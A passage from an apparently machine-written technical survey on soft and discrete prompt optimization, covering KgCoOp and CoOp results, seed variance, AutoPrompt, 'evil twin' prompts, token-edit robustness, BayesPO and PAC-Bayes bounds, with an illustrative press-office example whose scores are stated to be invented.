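Khashabi and colleagues measured a soft prompt's distance from a text at the model's input, where the prompt could be close to an irrelevant sentence and still solve the task. KgCoOp measures distance at the text encoder's output, which the classifier uses directly, so a prompt with a low penalty cannot classify very differently from the text it is compared with.

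### New runs in 2026

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, with the same eleven datasets and 16 images per class. CoOp scored 81.00 per cent on the fitted classes and 68.32 on the unseen ones, while KgCoOp scored 81.18 and 73.67. The penalty did not lower accuracy on the fitted classes in their runs, mainly because their CoOp did worse on flowers than in the earlier papers. One entry for KgCoOp looks like a copying error, since its accuracy on aircraft is 36.77 for both fitted and unseen classes, but correcting it would probably change the average by only a few tenths of a point.

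CoOp also made the model overconfident on unseen classes. Sharifdeen and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average difference between the probability a model gives its answers and the share that are right. On unseen classes it was 4.43 points for the handwritten prompt, 12.45 for CoOp and 3.71 for KgCoOp. Their method adds two terms to CoOp's loss, one of which keeps the mean and spread of the class vectors close to their original values. It reduced the error to 4.79 but raised accuracy on unseen classes by only one point, to 69.28 per cent, so better calibration doesn't mean that the prompt has learned to recognize those classes.

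They also measured the variance of unseen-class accuracy over three seeds on nine of the datasets. It averaged 1.55 for the conditional version and 0.57 for KgCoOp (standard deviations of about 1.2 and 0.8 points). For the conditional version it reached 4.41 on photographs of food, a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Their table omits plain CoOp, but unless its variance is far higher than that of the other two methods, seed variance cannot explain why CoOp scores five points below KgCoOp.

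Differences between implementations matter more. In papers from 2022, 2023 and 2026, CoOp scored 76.5, 76.5 and 75.6 per cent on the fitted ImageNet classes, but 67.9, 66.3 and 59.1 per cent on the unseen ones. Judged only on the fitted classes, the three prompts would seem almost equally good. This resembles the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, except that the training settings may have changed along with the seed.

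### Object detection with three seeds

The ten-image soft prompts in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* varied far more between seeds. Like the press office's model, the model generates text token by token, in this case a list of the objects in an image and the coordinates of a box around each. The soft prompt has only one to three vectors, placed between the image and the written request. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both the labels and the positions of the boxes.

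The researchers trained a prompt with three seeds on each of eight datasets. The standard deviation ranged from 12 to 43 per cent of the mean across the datasets and averaged 28 per cent. The table shows three of the datasets and the average of all eight.

| Dataset | No soft prompt | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacrosse | 14.2 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 13.2 |
| FLIR camera | 9.3 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
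| Airports from the air | 4.4 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Average of eight | 10.0 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

With seed 42, used in the main experiments, the soft prompt improved the score on all eight datasets. With each of the other seeds, it lowered the score on three datasets and the average gain disappeared. Much of this difference comes from one dataset with inconsistent figures, where seed 42 scored 28.8 in one table and about 12.6 in another. Without that dataset, the seeds' average gains are 4.4, 1.8 and 1.4 points. Seed 42 may have done best because the researchers compared positions and starting values for the prompt in single runs, probably with that seed.

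The variation came from training, since testing the same trained prompt three times gave a standard deviation of at most 0.51 points. LoRA varied less, with an average standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the soft prompts. The researchers attribute the difference to soft prompts having very few trainable values, whereas Chen and colleagues had concluded that fewer trainable parameters make a method more stable. On the FLIR images, LoRA's standard deviation of only 0.15 reflected consistently poor results, with a mean of 5.0, well below the 9.3 that the model scored without any training.

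They also trained soft prompts for Gemma 4, a model with 12 billion weights, and set aside some of the ten images to choose the prompt's length, learning rate and other settings. On the images set aside, the chosen settings beat a control by an average of 11.0 points. On the test images, they beat the model without a soft prompt by only 0.8 points, and did worse than it on three of eight datasets. As with the checkpoints that Chen and colleagues examined, the settings that score best out of many do so partly by luck.

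### From class vectors to generated text

KgCoOp needs only one stored vector per class for its penalty, but a language model has no vectors like wᵢ that a penalty could hold in place. A soft prompt for the press office changes the probability of every token in the rewritten notice. To limit that change, the office would have to choose a set of drafts and compare the model's next-token probabilities on them under the soft prompt with those under a written instruction.

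The penalty also depends on a good handwritten prompt. "A photo of a" works well for most of CLIP's classes, but the press office has no instruction that captures its house style. Keeping a soft prompt close to a poor instruction could hurt performance more, as it did on the satellite images, and would preserve less useful behavior. The 11-point loss may not apply here either, since it comes from a model with about 150 million weights that picks a class from a list.

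The cause of the drop in accuracy does apply to the press office's prompt. The office's training loss contains only its eight pairs, just as CoOp's contains only the fitted classes, so it does not constrain what the prompt does with a letter of condolence. More pairs about closures and budgets might improve how the prompt rewrites such notices without helping with condolences, just as extra images of the fitted classes did not help with the unseen ones. To detect this, the office would have to leave one whole kind of text out of training and test on it, because pairs held back at random would be of the same kinds as the rest.

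## Unreadable prompts after a token is changed

Researchers can delete, replace or move a token in an optimized token string and run the model again, whereas a soft prompt has no words to delete. How far the score falls after such a change depends partly on the search method that produced the string.

### One slot at a time

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts for masked language models, which fill in a blank in a text. To classify a film review, a program gives the model the review, followed by a few trigger tokens and then the blank. The trigger tokens are the prompt, and they are the same for every review. Each label has its own set of tokens, such as "marvelous" for a positive review. The program adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each label's tokens in the blank and picks the label with the highest total.

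Each trigger slot starts with a blank marker in it. The search then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick one slot, which currently holds some token c.
2. Run the model on a batch of fitted examples and compute g, the gradient of the log-probability of the correct labels with respect to the embedding in that slot.
3. For every token w in the vocabulary, estimate the gain from replacing c with w as (e_w − e_c)·g, where e_w and e_c are the embeddings of the two tokens. Keep the 10 or 100 tokens with the highest estimates.
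4. Put each of these candidates in the slot, run the model on a second batch, and keep the candidate that makes the correct labels most probable.
5. Score the new string on development data. At the end, return the best string of the whole search.

Step 3 takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas testing all 50,000 tokens in RoBERTa's vocabulary would take 50,000 forward passes. The estimate is a linear approximation, so step 4 checks the candidates directly. A variant in *Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) picks the slot at random and replaces its token only if a candidate lowers the loss.

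RoBERTa-large classified 91.4 per cent of film reviews correctly with the prompt "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", compared with 85.2 per cent with a handwritten prompt.

The search only swaps the contents of slots and can't change how many there are, so the user must choose the string's length beforehand. The gradient and the scores also depend on what the other slots hold, so a token stays in the string because it worked beside those neighbours and at that distance from the blank. Deleting a token shifts every later token to a new position and makes its two neighbours adjacent. Shin and colleagues call AutoPrompt "sometimes brittle" and attribute this to its greedy search. The number of slots mattered little in their tests. On a task that asks the model to complete facts, strings of five tokens scored 42.9 per cent and strings of seven scored 43.3, so some slots may contribute almost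 nothing.

### Deletion and shuffling on two inference datasets

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023) edited AutoPrompt strings for natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used RoBERTa-large and two datasets from the prefix-tuning experiments, CB and MNLI. For each dataset, they drew four samples of 200 training examples and fitted a ten-token string to each. One CB string is "diagnoses undert fueling Hist setups prev bound advertisers paper records", and its label tokens for a sentence that follows are "1930", "1830" and "1890". With this string, the model answered 75 per cent of the test questions correctly.

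For comparison, they fine-tuned all the model's weights on the same number of examples, using a handwritten three-token prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four samples.

| Edit | AutoPrompt, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Handwritten and fine-tuned, CB | Handwritten and fine-tuned, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 | 37.7 | 95.1 | 65.5 |
| One token deleted, average position | 62.9 | 37.4 | 94.4 | 61.8 |
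| One token deleted, worst position | 59.4 | 36.6 | 93.3 | 55.4 |
| Tokens shuffled | 54.2 | 34.3 | 92.7 | 59.3 |

Shuffling did the most damage to the CB strings. The original strings scored 18 points above the 50 per cent that comes from always giving CB's most common answer, and the shuffled strings kept less than a quarter of that advantage. Deleting a single token lowered accuracy at all ten positions, but by an average of only 5.4 points, or about three of CB's 56 test questions per string. Deleting the last seven tokens lowered accuracy to 51.3 per cent.

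Ishibashi and colleagues call the strings highly sensitive to deletion in their abstract but relatively robust to it in their conclusion. Their single-position results fit the conclusion better. They also report 56.7 per cent for deleting one token at random, which is hard to explain because the average over 100 random deletions should be close to the 62.9 per cent in the table.

The small losses on MNLI don't show that the strings are robust, because they scored 37.7 per cent on a three-way choice, which is close to chance, and so had little accuracy to lose. The comparison also doesn't establish that readable prompts withstand edits better, because fine-tuning had stored the task in the model's weights. On CB, the fine-tuned model still scored 94.6 per cent after the researchers deleted all three tokens of its prompt.

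Two annotators also changed the inputs while the strings stayed the same. They rewrote the second sentence in each of 100 pairs twice, once to keep the correct answer and once to flip it. For example, "The Wither's only had daughters" became "The Wither's did not have sons" (same answer) or "The Wither's had a boy" (flipped). When the answer stayed the same, the strings' accuracy rose slightly, from 54.5 to 55.5 per cent on CB and from 40.5 to 43.2 per cent on MNLI. When it flipped, their accuracy on CB fell to 42.3 per cent. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell much further, from 95.5 to 41.8 per cent, mainly because it had started higher.

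In a last test, Ishibashi and colleagues used the strings from each dataset on the other. The CB strings scored 36.1 per cent on MNLI, close to the 37.7 per cent for strings fitted to MNLI. The gap was larger on CB, where the MNLI strings scored 42.9 per cent, 25 points below the 68.3 per cent for strings fitted to CB.

### Unreadable twins of readable prompts

Accuracy on a three-way choice gives little information about how a prompt affects longer outputs. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, compared whole distributions of responses. They took a readable prompt p\*, such as "Describe the star formation process", and sampled 100 responses d₁, …, d₁₀₀ from the model. Then they searched for a token string p that made these responses as probable as possible. They measured the difference between the two prompts by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, estimated as

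d(p\* ‖ p) = (1/n) Σᵢ [log Pr(dᵢ | p\*) − log Pr(dᵢ | p)]

The true divergence is zero only if both prompts give every response the same probability. The first term doesn't depend on p, so lowering the divergence means lowering −Σᵢ log Pr(dᵢ | p), the same kind of loss used for a soft prompt. The search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, is similar to AutoPrompt. At each step, it considers replacements in every slot and keeps the best single swap.

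For the star prompt, the search returned a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's reconstruction from the same 100 responses, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 4.4 means that a typical response is about 80 times less probable than under the original prompt, and 16.3 means that it is about 12 million times less probable. These factors are for a whole response, so the difference per token is much smaller.

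The search was run on 100 prompts for Vicuna-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights. When it started from a guess by GPT-4, the optimized string was closer to the original prompt than GPT-4's guess in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent when it started from arbitrary tokens. The better strings therefore depend heavily on their readable starting point, and some remain readable. For a question about the line "I see not the waves but the hand of God", the optimized string is GPT-4's guess almost unchanged.

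Melamed and colleagues then shuffled the tokens of each readable prompt and of its twin, and recorded which moved further from its unshuffled version. The readable prompt was more sensitive to order than its twin in every pair for all seven sizes of Pythia and in 97 per cent of pairs for Phi-2, but in only 25 per cent for Mistral-7B. They report no significant difference for Vicuna, but for the strings that started from GPT-4's guesses the figure was 39 per cent, with a confidence interval of 29 to 48, so those twins were probably more sensitive than the originals. Ishibashi and colleagues' finding that order matters more for unreadable strings therefore does not hold for every model.

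Replacing single tokens gave a more uniform result. They replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a placeholder for unknown text and measured the divergence from the unedited prompt. The divergence was generally larger for the twins than for the original prompts, most clearly in Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2. They had expected only a few tokens to matter, but most replacements had an effect. In Pythia, then, a twin's effect depends more on which tokens it contains than on their order.

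The twins also worked on models that were not used in the search. The researchers gave 100 strings optimized on Vicuna to other models, and GPT-4 rated from 1 to 3 how well each response answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro got the top rating for 75 strings, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna-7B itself. This is a lenient test, because a response can answer the prompt without resembling what the original prompt would have produced. The strings had also started from GPT-4's guesses and often kept their main words. One string contains "aerate soil", which is most of the information another model needs to answer the prompt.

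A second transfer test avoided both problems because it measured divergence and started each search from arbitrary tokens. Strings optimized on the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on the largest, with 6.9 billion. Strings optimized on the largest model averaged 19.7 there and 18.0 on the smallest. Melamed and colleagues conclude from this drop that strings from large models transfer very well to small ones, but 18.0 is still 4.7 higher than the average for strings optimized on the smallest model itself. A later section covers other studies that moved AutoPrompt strings between models.

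### Last tokens, fillers and keywords

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2025), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked more closely at what each token contributes, using six models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They had a model continue Wikipedia passages for about eight tokens, then searched for ten-token strings that made it write exactly the same continuation, so each string was fitted to a single output. The figures below are for 208 strings on Pythia-6.9B unless another model is named.

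They first deleted tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed identical. This shortened 73.2 per cent of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Digits, punctuation and fragments of code made up 46.6 per cent of the deleted tokens but only 24.1 per cent of the tokens that remained. The surplus tokens are probably there because the length is fixed, so the search has to fill every slot.

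Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced each token in the shortened strings with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76.4 per cent of the tokens, at least one replacement was equivalent, meaning that it left the continuation identical. The number of equivalents varied widely, with a median of 15 and a mean of 303. The researchers call tokens with many equivalents "fillers" and those with few equivalents "keywords". The equivalents of a keyword tend to have a related meaning, as when "Iran" can replace "Tehran", while those of a filler are often unrelated number tokens, surnames or pieces of words.

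Unlike the other tokens, the last token almost always changes the continuation when it is deleted or replaced, and it usually forms a natural phrase with the words that follow. For example, one string ends in "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues."

The paper doesn't give a share for every type, but we can make an estimate from its figures if we count any token with more than fifty equivalents as a filler, which is the threshold the paper uses to colour its examples.

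| Type of token | Effect of an edit | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Prunable | Deletion leaves the continuation unchanged | 19% |
| Filler | Deletion changes it, but more than fifty replacements do not | 32% |
| Keyword | Deletion changes it, and so do nearly all replacements | 39% |
| Last token | Almost any edit changes it | 10% |

A single edit therefore does not always break an unreadable string. About two of a string's ten tokens can be removed without changing the output, though the share ranges from 4 per cent in OLMo-7B-Instruct to 29 per cent in Pythia-12B. Requiring an identical continuation is also a strict test, because some replacements change only a detail. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string changes the continuation from "making it the largest city in Arizona" to "making it the largest city in Canada".

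However, the claim is nearly true of random replacements. On average, 303 of the 10,000 tokens tried were equivalents, so a random replacement changes the continuation about 97 per cent of the time. Even for a token that counts as a filler, fewer than one replacement in a hundred may leave the continuation unchanged. This fits the result of Melamed and colleagues, who tried only one replacement for each token and rarely found it harmless.

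Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each prompt and compared the new continuation with the original using BLEU, a score for shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1. The average was 0.03 when they shuffled all the tokens and 0.06 when they left the last one in place. They had expected the earlier tokens to work as keywords whose order mattered little, but the 0.06 contradicts this. The scores may be low partly because shuffling separates the pieces of a word.

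Shuffling had much the same effect on readable text. The original Wikipedia passages scored 0.02 and 0.03 when shuffled after their prunable tokens were removed. Pruning could delete 61 per cent of the passages' tokens without changing the continuation, far more than for the strings. But the passages were also about four times as long, so this difference may have as much to do with length as with readability.

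The special role of the last token depends on the string's position. In these experiments, the string came directly before the output, and the models processed text from left to right. Ishibashi and colleagues put the blank before the string and used RoBERTa, which processes text in both directions. Deleting the last token there lowered performance by 5.4 points, the same as the average for all positions.

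### Rare tokens and distinct activations

A string might be fragile simply because it looks like nothing in the training data. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, optimized twins for 17 open models with up to three billion weights, and for a small model they had trained on children's stories. In the two cases where they had the training data, most of the twins' tokens were rarer in it than those of the readable prompts. They suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give those tokens a stronger effect during the search.

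They also trained simple classifiers on the activations at the last token of each prompt. These classifiers used only a few of the numbers in each activation and distinguished twins from readable prompts with high accuracy, even though both led to similar outputs. Classifiers trained to distinguish readable prompts from randomly generated ones did little better than chance, so unreadability alone probably doesn't distinguish the twins.

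Melamed, McCabe and Huang then tested whether this difference makes the twins fragile. They set the most distinctive numbers in the activations to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens stayed the same. In most layers, this affected the twins about as much as it affected the readable prompts. The difference in activations therefore doesn't explain why the twins are sensitive to edits.

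Deleting tokens gave results similar to those of Rakotonirina and colleagues. One token usually mattered far more than the others, and it was often the final punctuation mark. In one twin from the model trained on stories, deleting the final exclamation mark changed the output distribution by 14.0, while deleting "Timothy", the next most important token, changed it by 2.6. The gap was larger in the readable original, where deleting the full stop changed the distribution by 17.8 and deleting the name "Bob" changed it by 1.1.

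### Ten edits to one string

Two published edits show how much the position of the replaced token can matter. Pythia-6.9B continues the string "stylish 1876 painting escaped creditors Anne decides" with "to sell it to pay off her debts." When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced "Anne" with "Im", the continuation was still about selling the painting, but to a wealthy collector. When they replaced "creditors" with a pair of brackets, the model mentioned neither the debts nor the sale and wrote about taking a break from work and going for a walk.

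A full test edits every position. Suppose the press office places the string "1931 }} terse Moore fragment ister ;; reason second Notice" after each draft, directly before the model's rewrite. On 200 new drafts, rewrites made with the string beat those made with the bare request in 74 per cent of comparisons. The office then edits the string one token at a time, first deleting the token and then replacing it with "Smith". The scores are invented, but the mix of token types follows the shares above.

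| Position | Token | Type | Score after deletion | Score after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1931 | Filler | 64 | 73 |
| 2 | }} | Prunable | 74 | 72 |
| 3 | terse | Keyword | 52 | 51 |
| 4 | Moore | Filler | 62 | 74 |
| 5 | fragment | Keyword | 57 | 55 |
| 6 | ister | Filler | 63 | 73 |
| 7 | ;; | Prunable | 75 | 75 |
| 8 | reason | Keyword | 59 | 58 |
| 9 | second | Keyword | 61 | 60 |
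| 10 | Notice | Last token | 41 | 38 |

The ten deletions lower the score by 13.2 points on average, but individual effects range from a gain of one point to a loss of 33. Without "Notice", the string does worse than the bare request, which would score 50. Deleting "Moore" lowers the score by 12 points but replacing it does not lower the score at all, so the score depends on having a token in that position rather than on the name itself. For a keyword, the office could try a related word. If the string scores 71 with "brief" in place of "terse", its effect depends more on the word's meaning than on the exact token.

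With 200 drafts, a score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the one-point gain at position 7 is too small to distinguish from noise. The office could not run this test on its eight fitted pairs, because one changed result would move the score by 12.5 points.

Going by the table, the office could delete both prunable tokens. It tested each deletion with the other token still in the string, so it would have to score the eight-token string that lacks both before using it.

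## Token search on six examples

The searches in the previous section produced unreadable strings because they scored a string only by the output it led to. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) replaces one token at a time, as AutoPrompt does, but also favours prompts to which a language model gives a high probability as text. The paper fits each prompt to six examples and tests it on new ones. Most of the prompts are readable, but several work worse on the new examples than the prompts the search started from.

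### Energy and temperature

BayesPO assigns every prompt p an energy, computed from six inputs xᵢ and their correct answers yᵢ:

U(p) = −log Pr(p) − Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | p, xᵢ)

The first term measures how improbable the prompt is as text, so it is small for a fluent instruction and large for gibberish. The second is the same loss used to train a soft prompt.

*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) searched for ten-token questions that would make a small model give a particular answer. Without the first term, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search behind the "evil twins", found strings that made the answer more probable than the original question did but had almost no probability as text. Adding the first term did not fix this when the search started from random tokens. Random sampling gave the most fluent questions, but it had the advantage of starting from a question that another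 model had drafted. The paper fitted each question to a single answer, so its results don't show whether fluent prompts generalize better.

BayesPO also samples at random. In the main experiment, on a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion weights, it worked as follows:

1. Start from an instruction that a language model has written after seeing three of the six examples, and that did best on the other three. This is an existing method called APE.
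2. Go through the prompt's positions in random order. At each one, use the gradient of the energy to draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that should lower the energy and whose embeddings are close to the current one.
3. Compute the actual energy of the new prompt. If it is higher by Δ, accept the replacement with a probability of roughly e^(−Δ/T), where T is a number called the temperature. The exact rule also corrects for tokens that are easier to propose than to undo.
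4. Run eight copies of the search at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.8, and now and then let neighbouring copies swap prompts.
5. After 1,000 rounds, return the lowest-energy prompt that the copy at temperature 1.0 has visited.

The hotter copies can move away from a prompt that no single replacement improves, because they are more likely to accept a change that raises the energy. If a change raises it by 4, the chance of acceptance is about 2 per cent at temperature 1.0 and 11 per cent at 1.8. Zhou and Ou tested this by having the search fill in the third line of a four-line Chinese poem. A single copy started from the poem's first line and never moved away from it, while nine copies at different temperatures found the correct line.

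If steps 2 to 4 ran for long enough, they would visit prompts in proportion to e^(−U) and so produce many different prompts that explain the examples. Averaging the model's answers over these prompts would weaken the effect of any odd rule that only a few of them contained. Step 5 instead keeps a single prompt, which makes BayesPO an optimizer. Because that prompt is selected after up to 160,000 proposed replacements, some of its low energy will be due to luck.

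### Lower energy with better and worse accuracy

Zhou and Ou ran BayesPO on 24 small tasks, such as forming plurals or translating words, using twenty-token prompts for all but one. Average test accuracy rose from 60.0 per cent with the APE prompts to 63.2 per cent with BayesPO. Accuracy improved on thirteen tasks, fell on nine and stayed the same on two. The changes varied so much between tasks that the standard error of the average gain is about as large as the gain itself, 3.2 points. Without the most improved task, the average gain would be 1.0 point. Zhou and Ou used one sample of six examples per task and did not repeat the runs with other seeds, so their results don't show how much accuracy varies with the seed or the sample.

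Zhou and Ou list the energies for six tasks. The tasks are to give the second letter of a word (Second Letter), decide whether two sentences use a word in the same sense (Word in Context), pick out the animals in a list (Membership), find the words in a sentence that begin with a given letter (Starting With), subtract numbers, and turn sentences into the passive voice.

| Task | Energy before | Energy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
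|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Letter | 178.19 | 91.04 | 10 | 63 |
| Word in Context | 236.09 | 129.09 | 8 | 34 |
| Membership | 324.07 | 147.27 | 81 | 49 |
| Starting With | 190.53 | 141.22 | 33 | 14 |
| Difference | 85.57 | 72.44 | 100 | 100 |
| Passivization | 109.56 | 66.18 | 100 | 100 |

The energy fell on every task, and it fell most on Membership, which also lost the most accuracy. Chance in the test set is unlikely to explain the drops in accuracy. Most accuracies in the full results are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 test questions per task. With 100 questions, the drop is about five standard errors on Membership and about three on Starting With.

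The APE prompt for Membership asked for words that were or could be an animal. The new prompt asks for "words that are sorted and are or could be an animal" and adds "4-5 characters". If most of the animals in the six examples had names about as long as "lion" or "whale", this length rule would have made the correct answers more probable, and it would have led the model to leave out "elephant" in the test. Zhou and Ou think this is what happened, but they did not test the prompt again without the rule. That test would have settled the matter, and it was needed because the new prompt also demands sorted words and tells the model to "write" words instead of "select" them.

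The preference for natural text could not prevent this. The old prompt was ordinary English, whose improbability might come to 60 or 80 for twenty tokens, so most of the 177-point fall in energy must have come from the six answers, at more than 20 points each. A length rule adds only a few improbable tokens, so it easily lowers the total energy if it fits all six answers.

The wording of a prompt is a poor guide to how well it works. For English–French translation, the APE prompt had the direction backwards ("from French to English"). BayesPO corrected it, and accuracy fell from 49 to 40 per cent. For a task that involves picking the larger of two animals, the new prompt refers to two numbers and "the one that is more significant", yet accuracy rose from 51 to 66 per cent. The gain on Word in Context probably came from the words "simply type same", which specified how to phrase the answer.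 Accuracy on that task was still only 34 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

### Likelihood and correct answers

The mismatch could come from overfitting, but it could also arise because the energy depends on the probability of each correct answer's exact wording, whereas accuracy depends on what the model writes. A prompt can raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in a thousand, which lowers the energy by 14, without changing any output. Zhou and Ou don't report accuracy on the six fitted examples, so we can't compute a generalization gap for Membership or tell how much of the loss comes from each cause.

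Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *GFlowPO*, which trains one language model to write prompts for another. They had planned to reward a prompt for its probability as text multiplied by the probability of the correct training answers, which is BayesPO's energy in another form. But on most of their tasks, the probability of the training answers correlated only weakly with test accuracy, so they replaced that probability in the reward with the number of training examples answered correctly. Their method averaged 78.7 per cent on six classification tasks, 2.7 points above the next best. The standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the task.

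Scoring prompts by the number of correct answers removes the mismatch between probability and output, but the prompts could still overfit. With six examples, the score has only seven possible values, so many prompts would tie for first place, and the choice among them would depend on the preference for natural text.

### Counting the possible prompts

Statistical theory can limit how far a prompt's error rate on new examples may exceed its error rate on the fitted ones. If a single prompt is chosen before seeing the n examples, and the examples are independent draws from the task, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

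A search picks its prompt after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every prompt it might return. There are V^L strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of V. The probability that at least one of them has a gap above ε is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, V^L·e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability 1 − δ, the gap of every string, including the one the search returns, is at most

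ε = √[(L ln V + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For ten tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and δ = 0.05, L ln V is 108.2 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0. With six examples, the bound is √(111.2/12), or 3.04. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. It falls below 1 at 56 examples and reaches 0.1 at about 5,600. For a twenty-token prompt like BayesPO's, with the same vocabulary, the bound would be 4.3 at six examples.

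### Natural text as a prior

The derivation divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all V^L strings. An unequal division is just as valid as long as the shares add up to no more than δ and nobody uses the examples to set them. If prompt p receives the share δ·Pr(p), where Pr(p) is its probability under a language model, the same steps give

ε(p) = √[(ln(1/Pr(p)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

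This bound uses the improbability of the prompt in place of L ln V. Bounds of this kind belong to the PAC-Bayes family, and the distribution that sets the shares is called the prior. The table assumes that natural text has an improbability of about 3 per token.

| Prompt | Improbability | Bound at 6 examples | Bound at 200 examples | Examples needed for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen before seeing the examples | 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 150 |
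| Ten tokens of natural text | 30 | 1.66 | 0.29 | 1,650 |
| Any ten tokens | 108 | 3.04 | 0.53 | 5,560 |
| Sixty tokens of natural text | 180 | 3.91 | 0.68 | 9,150 |

A naturally worded prompt needs fewer than a third as many examples as an arbitrary string of tokens of the same length. Length can outweigh this advantage, so the press office's readable sixty-token instruction gets a weaker guarantee than any ten-token prompt. With six examples, the bound drops below 1 only for prompts with an improbability under 9, which are about three words long at most. Even a prompt chosen in advance could do 50 points worse than its score on the six examples.

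Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied both bounds to CLIP, the image classifier described earlier. Their search builds a separate prompt for each class by repeatedly adding whichever token gives the fewest errors on the training images, so L covers the prompts of all classes together. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the error was 2.3 per cent on the training images and 2.8 per cent on new ones. The counting bound limited the error on new images to 12.8 per cent, and using a language-model prior lowered that limit to 6.3 per cent. For a handwritten prompt on ImageNet, the limit was 31.9 per cent and the actual error was 25.6 per cent. These bounds are unusually tight for neural networks, whose bounds often exceed 100 per cent.

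The guarantees hold only if CLIP's training data did not include the images used in the search, which Akinwande and colleagues could not verify. Adding the prompts' improbability to the search objective also made them barely more coherent. As in the experiments of Nando Tezoh and colleagues, a greedy search did not reliably find natural wording even when the score included it.

### A prior that knows the task

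With few examples, the obvious way to tighten the bound is to raise the probability the language model assigns to good prompts. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) does this by putting a text c in the model's context before it computes a prompt's probability. The text can name the task, or an optimizer can fit it to some of the data.

Their theorem covers the second case. Of n examples, m serve to choose c, and only the remaining n − m count towards the bound. For a single prompt and an error rate, the average gap over repeated samples is at most

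√[E(ln(1/Pr(p | c))) / 2(n − m)]

where E is the average over samples. If half the examples go into choosing c, then c has to cut the improbability at least by half before the bound improves. With three of six examples left, it would have to bring the improbability below 6 for the bound to be under 1.

Madras and colleagues tested the approach on online comments that annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. A prompt optimizer rewrote a question for Gemini 2.0 Flash to minimize either the training error or a PAC-Bayes bound on the error. Their low-data setting used 150 to 300 comments, far more than six. The errors and bounds below are percentages. The bounds hold with 90 per cent confidence and assume 160 comments for every prompt.

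| Prompt | Text c | Improbability | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | None | 39.6 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 81.8 |
| Handwritten | Names the task | 26.9 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 64.4 |
| Optimized for accuracy | Names the task | 83.3 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 95.3 |
| Optimized for the bound | None | 44.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 73.4 |
| Optimized for the bound | Names the task | 17.4 | 13.1 | 11.2 | 46.8 |
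| Optimized for the bound | Fitted to earlier prompts | 28.9 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 58.7 |

The first two rows use the same handwritten prompt. Naming the task beforehand made this prompt about 300,000 times more probable and lowered the bound by 17 points. "Is this hate speech?" has the best bound. The prompt optimized for accuracy, a long question about hatred towards specific groups, had the lowest training error, but its error rose by 5.4 points on new comments, while the short question did slightly better on new comments than in training. This is what one would expect if the penalty on improbable prompts reduced overfitting, but the test errors are too close to confirm it, since all their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap.

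The best bound used a fixed sentence that names the task. The ordinary bound already covers this case, so the theorem about data-dependent priors is not needed. The text fitted to earlier prompts for the same task gave a weaker bound of 58.7 per cent, which is valid only if the earlier search used different comments.

A limit of 46.8 per cent is weak for a yes-or-no question. The paper's formula actually gives 61 per cent for this prompt, and halving the formula's last term gives the lower figure. Solving the underlying inequality exactly gives about 37 per cent, so the published figure still holds as an upper limit. With only six comments, even the prompt "Is this hate speech?" would have a gap bound of 1.30 by the simpler formula above.

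### Loose bounds and working prompts

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved by constructing a worst case that no bound that holds for every model and task can be much tighter than these. For six examples and a vocabulary of 50,000, their theorem shows that there is a model and a task for which, with 95 per cent probability, some prompt of only three tokens scores at least 95 points higher on the six examples than on the task as a whole.

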